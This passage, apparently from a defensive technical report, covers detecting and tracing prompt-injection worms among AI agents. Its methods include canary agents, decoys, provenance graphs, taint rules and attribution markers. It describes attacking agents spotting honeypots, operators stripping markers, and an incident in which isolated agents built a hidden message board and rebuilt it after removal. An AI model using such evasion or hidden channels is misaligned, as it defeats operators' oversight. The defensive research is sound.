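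The main advantage of a canary is that it can expose an attack without anyone having to recognise the payload's wording. Munirathinam (2026, *Beyond Pattern Matching*) ran a pattern-matching detector on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones without such wording. A canary could react to a subtle payload just as a working agent would, and the operator would see the result. But a monitor can catch a payload that never reaches a canary, so it makes sense to use both.

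A decoy tool is a cheaper form of bait. The operator adds a tool to an agent's list that no honest task would call, such as a fake administrator's console, and treats any call to it as a sign that someone has hijacked the agent. Munirathinam built such a detector and argues that a call to a decoy tool is certain proof of an injection. The evidence so far consists of twenty tests that checked whether the software works as intended but did not measure how often hijacked agents call the decoy. A payload that spreads by email can also do so without an administrator's console, so a decoy tool could miss the outbreak completely.

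The claim of certainty also looks too strong. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) placed a fake access key where attacking AI agents would find it, then cut off any agent that used it. In one run, an agent with a legitimate task and the correct key opened a debugging page, found the fake key, used it instead of its own and lost access. This happened once, with a small model, but it shows that an AI agent can use a planted key without an attacker steering it.

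### How many infections come before the first alarm

Suppose canaries make up a share s of all agents, and a payload is equally likely to infect any agent. Each new infection then has a probability s of being a canary. Let q be the probability that an infected canary raises an alarm, which allows for infections that the recording software fails to notice. Each infection therefore leads to an alarm with probability s × q, and the average number of infections up to the first alarm is

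1 / (sq).

With 400 canaries among 40,000 agents, s is 0.01. If q is 0.5, the alarm comes after an average of 1/(0.01 × 0.5) = 200 infections. If each infected agent infects 4.2 others, the total number of infections grows from 1 to about 5, 23, 97 and then 408, so it passes 200 in the fourth generation after the first case. If a generation takes two minutes, the alarm comes about eight minutes after the outbreak begins.

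Two hundred infections is an average. Half of outbreaks would trigger an alarm within about 140 infections, but one in twenty would reach about 600 before any canary reacted. The value of q is also a guess, because nobody has run an experiment to measure it.

The number of infections doesn't depend on R, but the time available does:

| Canaries among 40,000 agents | Average infections by the first alarm (q = 0.5) | Generation, if R = 4.2 | Generation, if R = 1.26 |
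|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,000 | 6th | 27th |
| 400 | 200 | 4th | 17th |
| 4,000 | 20 | 2nd | 7th |

Using ten times as many canaries cuts the number of infected agents to find and clean to a tenth. But against a fast payload, the alarm comes only about 1.6 generations sooner, or a little over three minutes if a generation lasts two minutes. Lowering R gains much more time. At R = 1.26, 400 canaries would raise the alarm after about 34 minutes, when still only about 200 agents were infected.

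Canaries are poor at detecting small outbreaks. If R is below 1 and a payload dies out after infecting 20 agents, 400 canaries would have only about a 10% chance of catching it. Such an outbreak does limited damage, but an attacker could be using it to test wordings, and the operator would usually miss these tests.

### Where to put canaries

The calculation above assumes that a payload is equally likely to reach every agent. In real networks, some members have many more contacts than others and tend to be infected sooner. An operator can take this into account when choosing where to put sentinels.

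In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) tested a simple way to find well-connected people without mapping a whole network. They chose 319 Harvard students at random, asked them to name friends, and followed both these students and 425 of the friends during the flu epidemic of late 2009. The epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends than among the randomly chosen students, based on diagnoses at the university health service, but only 3.2 days earlier based on students' own reports of symptoms.

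The method works because popular people appear on more lists of friends. If the average person has μ contacts, and the variance of that number is σ², then a friend of a randomly chosen person has on average

μ + σ²/μ

contacts. Suppose nine agents in ten have 5 contacts each and the remaining one in ten has 55. The average is 10 and the variance is 225, so a contact of a random agent has on average 10 + 225/10 = 32.5 contacts. A canary with that many contacts would be about 3.25 times as likely as an average agent to receive a payload. The expected number of infections before the first alarm would then fall from 200 to about 62, which brings the alarm forward by a little less than one generation.

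A canary has no existing contacts, so the operator would have to supply them. One way would be to pick working agents at random, see which channels and lists each one writes to, and add canaries to those. Busy channels would come up more often, just as popular students did. Asking agents or their owners how busy the agents are might not work as well, because in the Harvard study, students' opinions of their own popularity did not predict who would catch flu early.

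Placing sentinels well gives less extra warning when an outbreak spreads quickly. In *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks*, Herrera, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) simulated epidemics in three networks and monitored 1% of the people in each. In a network of 103,425 users of free wireless internet in Montreal, the most connected people reached a given level of infection 35 days before the whole population when R0 was 3, but only 18 days before when R0 was 5. The researchers also derived a formula in which sentinels gain roughly one doubling time of warning each time their centrality relative to the average doubles. Sentinels eight times as central as average are therefore about three doubling times ahead. That is six days for flu that doubles every two days, and about four minutes for a payload that doubles every 83 seconds.

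Their simulations also showed that sentinel placement doesn't always help. In a network of Venezuelan engineering students, most people had a similar number of contacts, so friends of random students did no better as sentinels than randomly chosen students. The same may be true of agents in a fixed workflow, where each passes work to the next. Infection rates among very well-connected sentinels overstate the size of an outbreak. In the Montreal network at an R0 of 3, their peak infection rate was 29 times that of the whole population. To estimate how many agents are infected, an operator would also need some canaries in randomly chosen places.

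Sentinels were easier to place for internet worms than for prompt exploits. Researchers used network telescopes, large blocks of unused internet addresses where almost any incoming traffic is suspicious. At Code-Red's rate of ten probes per second, a telescope covering 1/256 of all addresses would have received a probe from each infected machine about every 26 seconds. It would therefore have detected nearly all of them within about 20 minutes, the time each took to find a new victim.

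A payload that spreads among agents goes to addresses they already have, so an operator can't detect it by watching unused ones. The closest substitute would be a decoy contact in each agent's address book that no legitimate task would use. A payload that made agents write to all their contacts would reach the decoy in the first generation, but one that spread only in replies or through shared channels would never reach it.

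Bait placement mattered in Ghifiardi's experiments with attacking agents. In an exploratory test, a small model attacked a simulated database that had a real security hole and several decoys nearby. In both sessions with decoys, the agent used the hole, copied the protected records and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then closed the hole and put a fake key in its place, on the attacker's route. The system detected and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. These agents were attackers, not victims of an injection, and the tests used one simulated target, but placement probably matters for canaries too. An operator would learn very little from a canary mailbox that no working agent writes to.

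### Why a canary might stay silent

A canary gives a useful warning only if the payload that infects working agents also infects the canary. Suppose working agents adopt a payload with probability b and canaries adopt it with probability b_c. The average number of infections before the first alarm becomes

(b / b_c) × 1/(sq).

If the canaries are as susceptible as the workers, b / b_c is 1 and the earlier formula holds. If instead the workers run on Minimax-M2.5, with an adoption probability of 0.84, and the canaries run on Kimi-K2.5, with 0.40, the expected number of infections rises from 200 to 420. Canaries on a model that the payload cannot infect would never raise the alarm.

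The formula also suggests that canaries give earlier warning if they are easier to infect than the workers. If workers adopt a payload 5% of the time and canaries 40%, the average falls to 25 infections. An operator could therefore run some canaries on older or less resistant models, much as Florida's officials relied on birds that the virus readily infected. But these canaries would also raise alarms about payloads that pose little danger to the working agents, and they may not be more susceptible to every payload, especially one designed for a particular newer model. The safest plan is probably to match most canaries to the models in use and add a few that are easier to infect.

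A canary's susceptibility is hard to judge without testing it on the right kind of exposure. The models that Wu and colleagues tested caused harm 5 to 45 percentage points more often after taking over unsafe work than after a direct harmful request, so a test that used only direct requests would have understated their susceptibility.

A canary's settings matter as much as its model. A canary inside OpenClaw's sandbox would not have detected the worm while working agents without the sandbox became infected. To keep a canary from infecting others, the operator should therefore restrict what leaves it and change as little as possible about how it reads and acts. The operator also has to update canaries whenever the working agents change, or the canaries will no longer match them.

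Some payloads lie dormant until, for example, the agent restarts, a certain date arrives, or a particular customer's name appears. If the trigger is the same for every agent, the delay slows the spread as well as the alarm, and the estimate of 1/(sq) infections still holds. The danger is a trigger that working agents meet and canaries don't. To set off more payloads, an operator could restart canaries more often than other agents and give them realistic files and a long message history. Checking settings files for changes would also reveal a payload that has stored itself there, even if it hasn't activated yet. But these measures would miss a payload in a shared document that activates only for, say, agents that can approve payments. To catch it, a canary would need to appear able to approve payments too.

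### Whether attackers can recognise decoys

An attacker who can identify canaries can avoid them. The best evidence comes from tests on honeypots, which are fake network services that defenders set up to attract intruders. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that an AI attacker correctly identified 19% of honeypots without special guidance and 97% when its instructions explained how to recognise them. It mistook a real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The paper also showed that an attacker could disable one kind of honeypot without setting off its monitoring and make another kind report false information, so operators can't assume they are safe because a decoy has raised no alarm.

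These were network services, not canary agents, and the guidance described known features of the open-source honeypots in the test. If a vendor sold the same canary to every customer, attackers could probably learn its features in the same way. A privately built canary that the operator changed from time to time would be harder to study. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, call deception a "depreciating asset" because a technique loses value as knowledge of it spreads. They use AI agents to design new decoys and to test whether other agents recognize them as decoys.

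Their experiments also show how attacking agents can recognise decoys. In one test, a fake service contained hidden text asking the agent to reveal which model it ran on. In all 21 sessions analysed, the agent identified the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of them it then called the machine a honeypot or trap because of it. When the service instead asked for the model's name as an ordinary step in connecting, no agent treated the request as hostile during the attack. The researchers also excluded 20 sessions because the agents had looked up the computer's network name, which contained the word "trap".

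A canary agent could make similar mistakes, such as replying at perfectly regular intervals, having no messages older than last week, or never asking anyone a question. An operator could avoid this by using an isolated twin of a working agent as the canary, with the same model, settings and files, and sending it a copy of everything the working agent receives. An attacker would see only the working agent, and the twin would also solve the problem of matching. However, this would double the computing cost for each agent copied, and the twin would read real people's messages.

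It is also harder for infected agents to recognize canaries than for the attacker. The attacker can study a network before releasing a payload, but each infected agent then has to decide for itself which contacts to avoid. The payload would need instructions for this, which would make it longer and perhaps more likely to fail. Every contact that infected agents skip out of caution also lowers c, the rate at which they expose others, so a payload that avoided canaries very carefully would spread more slowly.

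### The cost of false alarms

An operator who disconnects agents after every alarm will sometimes stop legitimate work unnecessarily. If each of the 400 canaries raises a false alarm once every hundred days, the company will average four false alarms a day, which is too many to disconnect agents each time.

Waiting for a second alarm would filter out most false alarms with little delay. The average number of infections before two alarms is 2/(sq), or 400 in the example. With an R of 4.2, the outbreak grows from 200 to 400 infections in about half a generation. At four false alarms a day, two would occur within eight minutes of each other by chance only about once every eleven days. Requiring both canaries to have copied the same text would make such coincidences rarer still. A real outbreak also produces more alarms with each generation, while unrelated false alarms arrive at a roughly steady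 rate.

Some false alarms would come in groups, however. If the personnel department sends out a notice asking every recipient to pass it on, many canaries may copy it at once, and so will a fresh canary when the operator runs the check. The recording software could not easily tell such a notice from a payload, because both get agents to spread them. A person would have to decide, or the operator would need a list of approved announcements, which an attacker might try to imitate.

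Because alarms can be wrong, it makes sense to start with a response that is easy to undo. Ghifiardi's system blocked only the agent that used the fake key, and only for 15 minutes. In a test on Google Cloud, an attacker logged in to a honeypot, and the system refused its next request for data within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, even though the attacker held a valid key. The system answered all 100 requests from another client. This was a single trial with one attacker, but it suggests that software can act on an alarm in well under a second if the operator lets it act without asking a person first.

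## Tracing a payload inside one operator's system

When a canary agent raises an alarm, the operator knows of one infected agent and perhaps has the text that infected it. Contact tracing has to find where the text came from and which working agents also read it. Human contact tracers rely on what patients remember, but an operator who runs all the agents can use software to record every message and file that passes between them. This record, called a provenance graph, shows which agents wrote and read each item, and when.

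### What the log has to record

Each time an agent reads or writes something, the log must record the agent, the item, the item's version, and the time. Items include messages, shared documents, web pages, add-on packages, and the agent's own memory and settings files. The version matters because a document can be harmless in the morning and carry a payload by noon. Software can identify a version by its hash, a short code computed from the content. Changing even one character changes the hash. The log also has to link successive runs of an agent that share a memory, since the agent may read a payload on Monday and act on it on Friday.

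Ordinary logs leave much of this out. When an agent deletes a file, a list of tool calls looks the same whether the agent followed its user's request or a poisoned document, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*. In their comparison of existing kinds of records, plain logging gave no direct evidence of how a risk passed from one agent to another, and tracing tools, which follow a request through a system, gave only partial evidence. They built a plug-in for OpenClaw that keeps a fuller record and used it to reconstruct four staged attacks, which is too few to estimate how often the reconstruction would fail.

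*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds the graph while agents work. Every computer runs a background program that handles all messages, file access and outside actions for its agents. The agents don't hold the passwords needed to bypass it, so the log doesn't rely on them to report their own actions accurately. Each program keeps its own log, and a central coordinator merges the logs into one graph.

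Each point in this graph is one run of an agent or one version of an item. An arrow leads from a run to whatever it wrote, from an item to each run that received it, and from one run to the next if they share a conversation or memory. Because every arrow points forward in time, the graph never loops, even if two agents repeatedly write to each other. Recording adds little time. Complete workflows took 0.7% to 4.5% longer with the tracing and containment layer than without it.

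### The taint rule

Once the operator knows where a payload entered, software can mark everything it may have reached. AIRLOCK's rule is that an agent or item is tainted if it is an origin, or if it used a tainted input after that input became tainted. In symbols, v is tainted if it belongs to the set of origins, or if there is some tainted u that v used, with

t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v),

where the left side is the time when u became tainted and the right side is the time when v used it.

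Suppose six agents, A to F, work for the same company, and A opens an email that contains a payload.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | B reads a shared document (version 1) | B stays clear |
| 10:00 | A opens the email | A is tainted |
| 10:01 | C sends E a message, and E reads it | E stays clear |
| 10:03 | A edits the shared document, creating version 2 | Version 2 is tainted |
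| 10:05 | C reads version 2 | C is tainted |
| 10:08 | C sends D a message, and D reads it | D is tainted |
| 10:15 | F reads a report that D wrote at 10:12 | F is tainted |

A list of contacts without times would connect all six agents. The taint rule marks only A, C, D and F. It clears B, which read the document before A altered it, and E, which received a message from C before C read the altered version. The hash confirms which version B read even if two computers' clocks disagree. But if B opens the document again at 10:20, B becomes tainted from then on.

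Taint marks possible exposure, so a tainted agent may never have read the payload. In the example, D reads the payload only if C adopted it and passed it on. The AgentWorm projection used an adoption probability of 0.40 for its most resistant model. At that rate, and if infected agents always pass the payload on, C is infected with probability 0.40 and D with probability 0.16. F then has a 16% chance of having read the payload and about a 6% chance of being infected, but the rule marks F the same way it marks A.

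### Tracing forward and backward

Forward tracing follows the arrows from a known origin to everything downstream, but agents keep working during the search. In one of AIRLOCK's experiments, a smart-home assistant read a corrupted device schedule, and the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant began answering requests. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks were typically tainted. In seven other workflows, when a late alarm arrived, taint had reached about half of the tasks it would eventually reach. The agents had requested only one of the 76 harmful outside actions that were still preventable, and the other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run. The software therefore can't stop at a list of past contacts and has to keep applying the taint rule to each new read.

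Tracing also has to keep up with the agents. AIRLOCK worked well with about ten agents on three computers, but its central coordinator fell behind in a stress test with 63 agents. When those agents were spread over 63 simulated sites, journal entries typically arrived 50 to 90 seconds late, well past the tightest deadline in the earlier table (14 seconds). Zhan and colleagues suggest splitting the coordinator's work among several machines.

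Backward tracing starts from an agent that misbehaves and follows the arrows upstream to find what infected it. It tends to find unusually well-connected sources, an effect that Kojaku and colleagues (2021) analysed for human contact networks. An agent that infects twelve others is the source of twelve cases, so a tracer who starts from a random case is twelve times as likely to arrive at it as at an agent that infected one. If infected agents infect R others on average, with variance V, the source of a randomly chosen case has infected on average

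R + V/R

agents, including the one the tracer started from. This has the same form as the earlier formula for how many contacts a friend has.

Suppose nine out of ten infected agents infect nobody, perhaps because they only write private replies, and the tenth posts in a busy channel and infects 12. R is then 1.2 and V is 12.96, so the formula gives 1.2 + 10.8 = 12. Forward tracing from a random infected agent finds 1.2 new cases on average, while tracing back to its source and then forward finds 11. The advantage mostly disappears if every infected agent infects about the same number. If each infects exactly two, the backward step finds one extra case.

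Finding the source can be hard because an agent may have read dozens of items before it misbehaved. Zhan and colleagues tested backward tracing in a simulation in which the alarm identified only a downstream symptom. AIRLOCK ranked the true origin first in 37% of cases and among the top three in 97%. In 36 runs on real computers, the agent or item that triggered the alarm always ranked first and the true origin second, because the software could rank them only by distance. Containment that started from the top-ranked candidate stopped the fault in 27 runs. The other nine runs all used the one workflow in which the origin had also fed branches not included in the alarm. An operator would do better to treat the whole shortlist as possible origins and trace forward from each.

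Healthy agents can help narrow the list of possible sources. If several agents read the same document and only one misbehaved, the document looks less likely to be the source. But this evidence is weaker when tracing payloads than when tracing ordinary corrupted data. At an adoption probability of 0.40, six in ten agents that read a real payload would stay healthy.

### Which input did the agent use?

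A payload is hardest to trace inside the agents. Because a model reads all its inputs as one run of text, an operator can't tell from an ordinary log which part led to a particular action. The operator can assume that every input mattered, ask the agent which one did, or look for copied text, but each method produces its own kind of error.

By default, AIRLOCK counts every input that an agent received as used, unless the agent's run declares otherwise. This rule misses nothing that the log covers, but it traces too many agents. Zhan and colleagues tried it on three commercial coding agents that revised a document together and left notes on a shared board. An out-of-date copy of the document led to three faulty notes, and the rule marked 11 of the board's 22 notes as tainted. It also couldn't remove the mark when an agent read a tainted item in order to correct it.

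The excess of tainted agents over infected ones grows with each generation. If a separate set of five agents reads what each agent writes, the number of tainted agents multiplies by 5 per generation, whatever the adoption probability. At an adoption probability of 0.40, infections only double. After four generations, the newest generation contains 625 tainted agents and 16 infected ones, so the operator would have to investigate about 39 agents for each infected one.

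Asking the agent gives a much shorter list, but a payload could make the agent leave out the item that infected it. Even an uninfected agent may be wrong about its own reasons, since its account is only more text the model produced. AIRLOCK's option to declare inputs has this weakness if the model writes the declaration.

Text matching doesn't rely on the agent's own account. If a message repeats a long stretch of a suspicious document, the agent very probably used that document. This works well for links and packages, but when models paraphrase the payload, the match weakens with each generation, and an exact search fails if one word changes. A search for similar wording would find more of these copies, but also more false matches.

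### Estimating what drove an action

Several research groups have tried to work out which input caused a given action. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing methods into three kinds. Some follow data, for instance when a value from one tool's output appears in the next tool call. Some estimate how much each passage contributed to the model's output. Others remove a passage, run the agent again and check whether it still takes the same action.

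Yao and colleagues illustrate the gaps with an agent that a user asked to download software and upload it elsewhere. Hidden text on the download page made the agent give the attacker access to an account and, several steps later, erase its own working memory. The erase command took no input values, so a method that follows data couldn't connect it to the earlier steps. Scoring passages might identify the web page but wouldn't reveal the other malicious steps. Removing passages would produce false leads, because removing legitimate material also changes what an agent does.

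AgentTracer starts from a suspicious tool call and goes back to the last user request before it. A language model reads the agent's reasoning records from that stretch and identifies the information each tool call relied on. Software joins these decisions into a graph. The model also turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, targets and conditions, including unstated steps such as opening a file before sending it. AgentTracer then marks every call that falls outside the list and follows the marked calls backward. If the trail ends at outside content, such as a web page or an email, AgentTracer reports that content as the source.

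Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 300 logs of successful attacks from each of two benchmarks, mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It detected 98.7% of the attacks in one set and 96% in the other, and identified the exact log line where the payload had entered in 93.3% and 95% of cases, respectively. It recovered about 90% of the malicious calls, and about 94% of the calls it reported were malicious. Yao and colleagues report an 18% to 54% improvement over earlier methods in locating the entry point.

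Those are good results for one agent, but small errors compound along a chain of infections. If each backward step succeeds 94% of the time and errors are independent, a tracer reaches the origin of a five-step chain about 73% of the time. AgentTracer also examines only the log entries after the latest user request. If a payload arrived last week and stayed in a memory file, the method could at best lead back to the file, and the operator would need the provenance graph to find out who wrote it. AgentTracer needs the agent's reasoning records, which a vendor may not supply in full, and it covers only attacks that lead to tool calls.

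*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) addresses the related problem of stopping a hijacked agent before it acts. The software makes the agent state where each value in a tool call came from and whether the agent copied, derived or made up the value. Sequeira and colleagues do not fully trust these statements, so they add three checks. The first compares the call with patterns from earlier legitimate runs, and the second compares sensitive values with a list of known ones from trusted sources. In the remaining cases, a separate language model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

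On two public benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. These figures aren't directly comparable to AgentTracer's, because Agent-Sentry decides whether to allow an action and doesn't have to identify the right source. They are also weak evidence of how accurate the agent's statements are, since the other checks can compensate for a false one. Agent-Sentry doesn't address attacks that change only what an agent writes in its answer. If other agents read those answers, a payload could spread that way without triggering any check.

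An operator could use Agent-Sentry's statements as a first clue and AgentTracer's analysis to check the cases that matter most. The broad taint rule would still be useful as an outer limit on the possible sources. If AgentTracer traced a case to a source that the log didn't show the agent receiving, either the analysis would be wrong or the log would be incomplete.

### PropGuard, from tracing to repair

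AgentTracer examines one agent at a time. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a malicious instruction through a group of agents and then tries to repair the damage. It works in three stages.

PropGuard first builds a graph with one point for each agent in each round of conversation. Arrows connect an agent's state in one round to its state in the next, and connect a sender to each agent that used its message. A light version of the graph contains only what each agent wrote, and a full version adds the messages, memories and tool results in the agent's context.

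A small neural network then scores every point in the light graph for risk. A language model called the inspector explores the full graph from each of the three highest-scoring points. At every step, it receives the neighbourhood of the points it has collected and either adds another point or stops. This lets it trace from an agent that shows symptoms back to the agent that infected it, or forward to others.

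In the third stage, another model classifies each point the inspector collected as harmful or not and identifies whether the trouble came from a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself. Harmful points with no harmful point before them count as sources. In the same stage, PropGuard repairs the sources, for instance by cleaning a poisoned memory or making an agent answer again without the injected instruction. It then replays everything downstream in order, so each affected agent recomputes its work from the corrected inputs.

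Yan and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on groups of agents arranged in a chain, a tree, a star or a random network, which makes 20 combinations. Three attacks used injected instructions to push a wrong answer to quiz questions, one used poisoned tool output, and one used poisoned memories. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations, calculated from the published results.

| Defence | What it does | Agents compromised | Tasks protected |
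|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41% | 60% |
| AgentXposed | Questions suspicious agents and removes them | 43% | 59% |
| Challenger | Has agents question each other's work | 41% | 61% |
| AgentSafe | Limits what data agents may send and store | 35% | 67% |
| Inspector (an older method) | Adds an agent that checks and corrects messages | 34% | 67% |
| GUARDIAN | Removes agents that behave unusually | 22% | 80% |
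| G-Safeguard | Cuts the outgoing links of flagged agents | 21% | 80% |
| INFA-Guard | Replaces attackers and corrects infected agents' output | 19% | 81% |
| PropGuard | Traces the source, repairs it and replays | 11% | 90% |

PropGuard left the smallest share of agents compromised in all 20 combinations, from 5% to 21%. On average, it did best against poisoned memories (6%) and poisoned tools (8%), and worst against one of the quiz attacks (18%).

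Further tests on the random network show which parts of PropGuard matter. Against that quiz attack, PropGuard left 18% of agents compromised. When Yan and colleagues replaced the inspector's choices with a search that spread outward from the starting points, the figure rose to 34%. Hiding the messages, memories and tool results from the inspector had the same effect. Cutting off the harmful points instead of repairing them left 23% of agents compromised and protected 77% of tasks instead of 83%. In one example, the risk scores pointed only to agents that the attackers had influenced, but the inspector still traced the attack back to all the poisoned memories and wrongly named only one healthy agent.

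Yan and colleagues trained the inspector by rewarding it for matching the true path of each attack, which they knew only because they had simulated the attacks. An operator wouldn't know the true path in a real outbreak. The inspector trained only on random networks but also worked, without further training, on chains, trees and stars. However, the training and test attacks followed the same published procedure, so a payload that spread differently might be harder to trace.

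The attacks were also simpler than a worm. A compromised agent typically repeated a wrong answer, and no payload had to copy itself into a settings file to survive. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and the defence acted after three rounds of conversation. The shares of tasks protected are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks per combination, so differences of a few percentage points between defences in a single combination mean little. Replay would also be harder in ordinary use than on a quiz, because an operator can make an agent recompute a summary but can't recall an email it has already sent to a customer.

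### Contacts missing from the log

All these methods assume that the log contains the contacts that spread the payload. AIRLOCK can trace only what passes through its background programs, so an agent that exchanged text some other way would leave a gap in the graph. The tracer would then also miss every infected agent further along that branch. If each contact has an independent 90% chance of being logged, a tracer can follow a chain of five infections to its end only 59% of the time.

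Missing contacts can also keep an outbreak alive on their own. Suppose the operator disconnects every traced agent before it can infect others, and the log holds a fraction m of the contacts that cause infections. Each infected agent then leaves R(1 − m) untraced cases, and the outbreak ends only if

m > 1 − 1/R.

At R = 4.2, the log must cover more than 76% of those contacts. At R = 1.26, 21% is enough.

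Operators may not know which contacts they are missing. In the audit mentioned earlier, Wu and colleagues read the source code and published settings of 14 deployments in which agents were supposed to work separately, and ran five small experiments. Three freshly made markers passed between the two mini-SWE-agent containers. Reading a marker failed before the other container had published it, which rules out a copy that was there from the start.

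Other deployments had different weak points. Runs of WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, can share the same site and accounts, so one agent could leave text that another finds, even if the two never run at the same time. In SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, separate attempts at a task shared a workspace during scoring, and one could overwrite the other's files. But the same kind of direct read failed in Harbor, another tool for running agents, which gives each session its own network.

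The audit shows that these paths exist but doesn't measure how often agents use them. Wu and colleagues supplied the address of the other container in their experiment, and no AI model took part. But agents have found such paths themselves. In the July 2026 incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were meant to be isolated from one another. According to Zhan and colleagues, the agents legitimately held shared credentials for a software repository and used them to turn it into a message board. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity, but nobody saw how much it mattered. After staff stopped the experiments and wiped the repository, newly started agents built another board within two days, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. A provenance graph that recorded only direct messages between agents would have contained none of these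 contacts.

An operator can look for hidden paths before an outbreak with the method Wu and colleagues used in their experiment, which would work as a routine check. The operator plants a fresh canary marker in one agent's files, then searches the logs of agents that should have no access to it. During an outbreak, if the graph shows no path between two agents that carry the same payload, either both read it from the same outside source or the log is missing a contact. The operator should then search the text of all recent inputs instead of relying on the graph.

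## Tracing between organisations, and what privacy allows

An operator's provenance graph covers only its own systems. If an infected agent emails a payload to another company, the trail continues in logs the operator can't read. Tracing backward is just as hard. A firm that receives infected messages can see their text, the sending address and the network traffic, but not who runs the agent or which model it uses. The model's host can see every call and the account that made it, but not what the agent did with the answer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this missing link the attribution gap.

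The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example of this gap. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agents had done, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in the security test that the agents came from. Nothing in the attack traffic pointed to OpenAI, so the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

Companies that already work together can close part of the gap in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that each agent have an identity traceable to a responsible organisation. Each organisation would also sign the records of its own agents' actions and add them to a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can make. It commits the organisation to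 its account but doesn't prove that the account is true. The arrangement also covers only its members, and an agent that reads public web pages or accepts email from anyone will meet many agents outside it.

### Planting a marker for the vendor to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to identify an unknown agent's account without its operator's help. An authority, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victims. If an agent keeps sending a firm infected replies, the authority writes back as an ordinary correspondent would and includes a canary marker, such as an invented reference code. When the agent passes the message to its model, the code enters the model vendor's log.

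The authority notes the time and sends the code to every participating vendor, since it doesn't know which one hosts the model. It also sends a narrow time window, with some allowance for queues and clocks that disagree. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and produces a ranked list of those that contain the marker. The vendor can then warn or suspend the account, or give the candidates to the authority to investigate. Because each vendor runs its own search, the authority sees no unrelated sessions. The amount of searching depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log.

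When an agent doesn't accept incoming messages, the authority has to guess where it will go next, such as the next server in a sequence, and plant a marker there with software that records when something reads it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the marker, so the authority learns nothing but doesn't accuse anyone falsely.

A reference code is an exact-string marker, which the paper calls a lexical canary. It fails if anything rewrites the text before the model sees it. A malicious operator could rewrite the text deliberately, but ordinary software also does so, for instance when it summarises a web page or shortens a long conversation.

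Meaning-based markers, or semantic canaries, are meant to survive rewriting. The authority marks a message with properties such as a caller's mood, a topic or a page layout. Many callers are angry, so one property isn't enough to identify a marked message. The authority therefore draws k properties at random from a list of n, keeps the draw secret from the operator, and works them into the text. The vendor's classifier looks for these properties in each session and reports a match if it finds at least m of them. Drawing five properties from a list of 30 gives 142,506 possible combinations, so an operator who knows the whole list still doesn't know which five to remove.

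### How reliably the markers work

When the operator didn't filter its input, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a server's response. The location of these markers mattered more when a filter processed the text first. In tests with an agent that solved hacking exercises, a filter that stripped tracking codes let through 90% of markers in file names but only 24% of those in a page's hidden metadata.

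They tested meaning-based markers in three settings, using 180,000 synthetic conversations, about 200,000 real web pages and 150 hacking sessions as unmarked comparison material. Every marked item carried five markers. The table shows how often the vendor's search found marked items without interference and after each of two kinds of rewriting. In the targeted kind, the operator knew the full list of properties and rewrote any that it noticed.

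| Setting | Markers required | Found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked items matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting hid most marked conversations, but it also damaged them. With nine markers per conversation, however, the search still found 85% of the conversations after rewriting, and the rewritten messages had lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. An operator could instead discard everything that contained enough of the listed properties. In tests with more markers and stricter thresholds, this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations and 46% of ordinary web pages.

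The detection rates for web pages and hacking sessions may be overestimates, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more text. The false-match rate for hacking sessions is imprecise because it comes from only 150 sessions.

Even a low false-match rate produces many candidates at a large vendor. If 10,000 conversations were active during the window, a rate of 1.5% would add about 150 innocent accounts to the list. The authority could send the agent a second message with a fresh draw of markers and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, two or three innocent accounts would remain, and the right account would still be on the list about 93% of the time. In practice the errors would overlap somewhat, because a conversation that naturally shows many of the properties is more likely to match any draw.

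Exact-string markers would probably be enough for most infected agents. Their operators are victims with no reason to remove markers, and a payload can't strip a marker from a message before the model reads it unless it has also changed the agent's software. But the search finds the account of the infected agent's operator, not the attacker's. That operator then has to trace the payload back through its own logs, possibly to another company, which has to do the same.

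The protocol depends on the vendor, so it can't find an agent whose operator runs the model on its own computers. A payload that passes through such an agent leaves a gap in the trace. Chocron and colleagues also assume that vendors keep logs linked to accounts and search them honestly, and that there is an authority whose requests vendors accept. Who could compel an unwilling vendor is a separate legal question. Even with full cooperation, someone has to check each request before the search and review the candidates afterwards, which would be hard to do within a deadline of minutes.

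### Warning exposed agents instead of finding an owner

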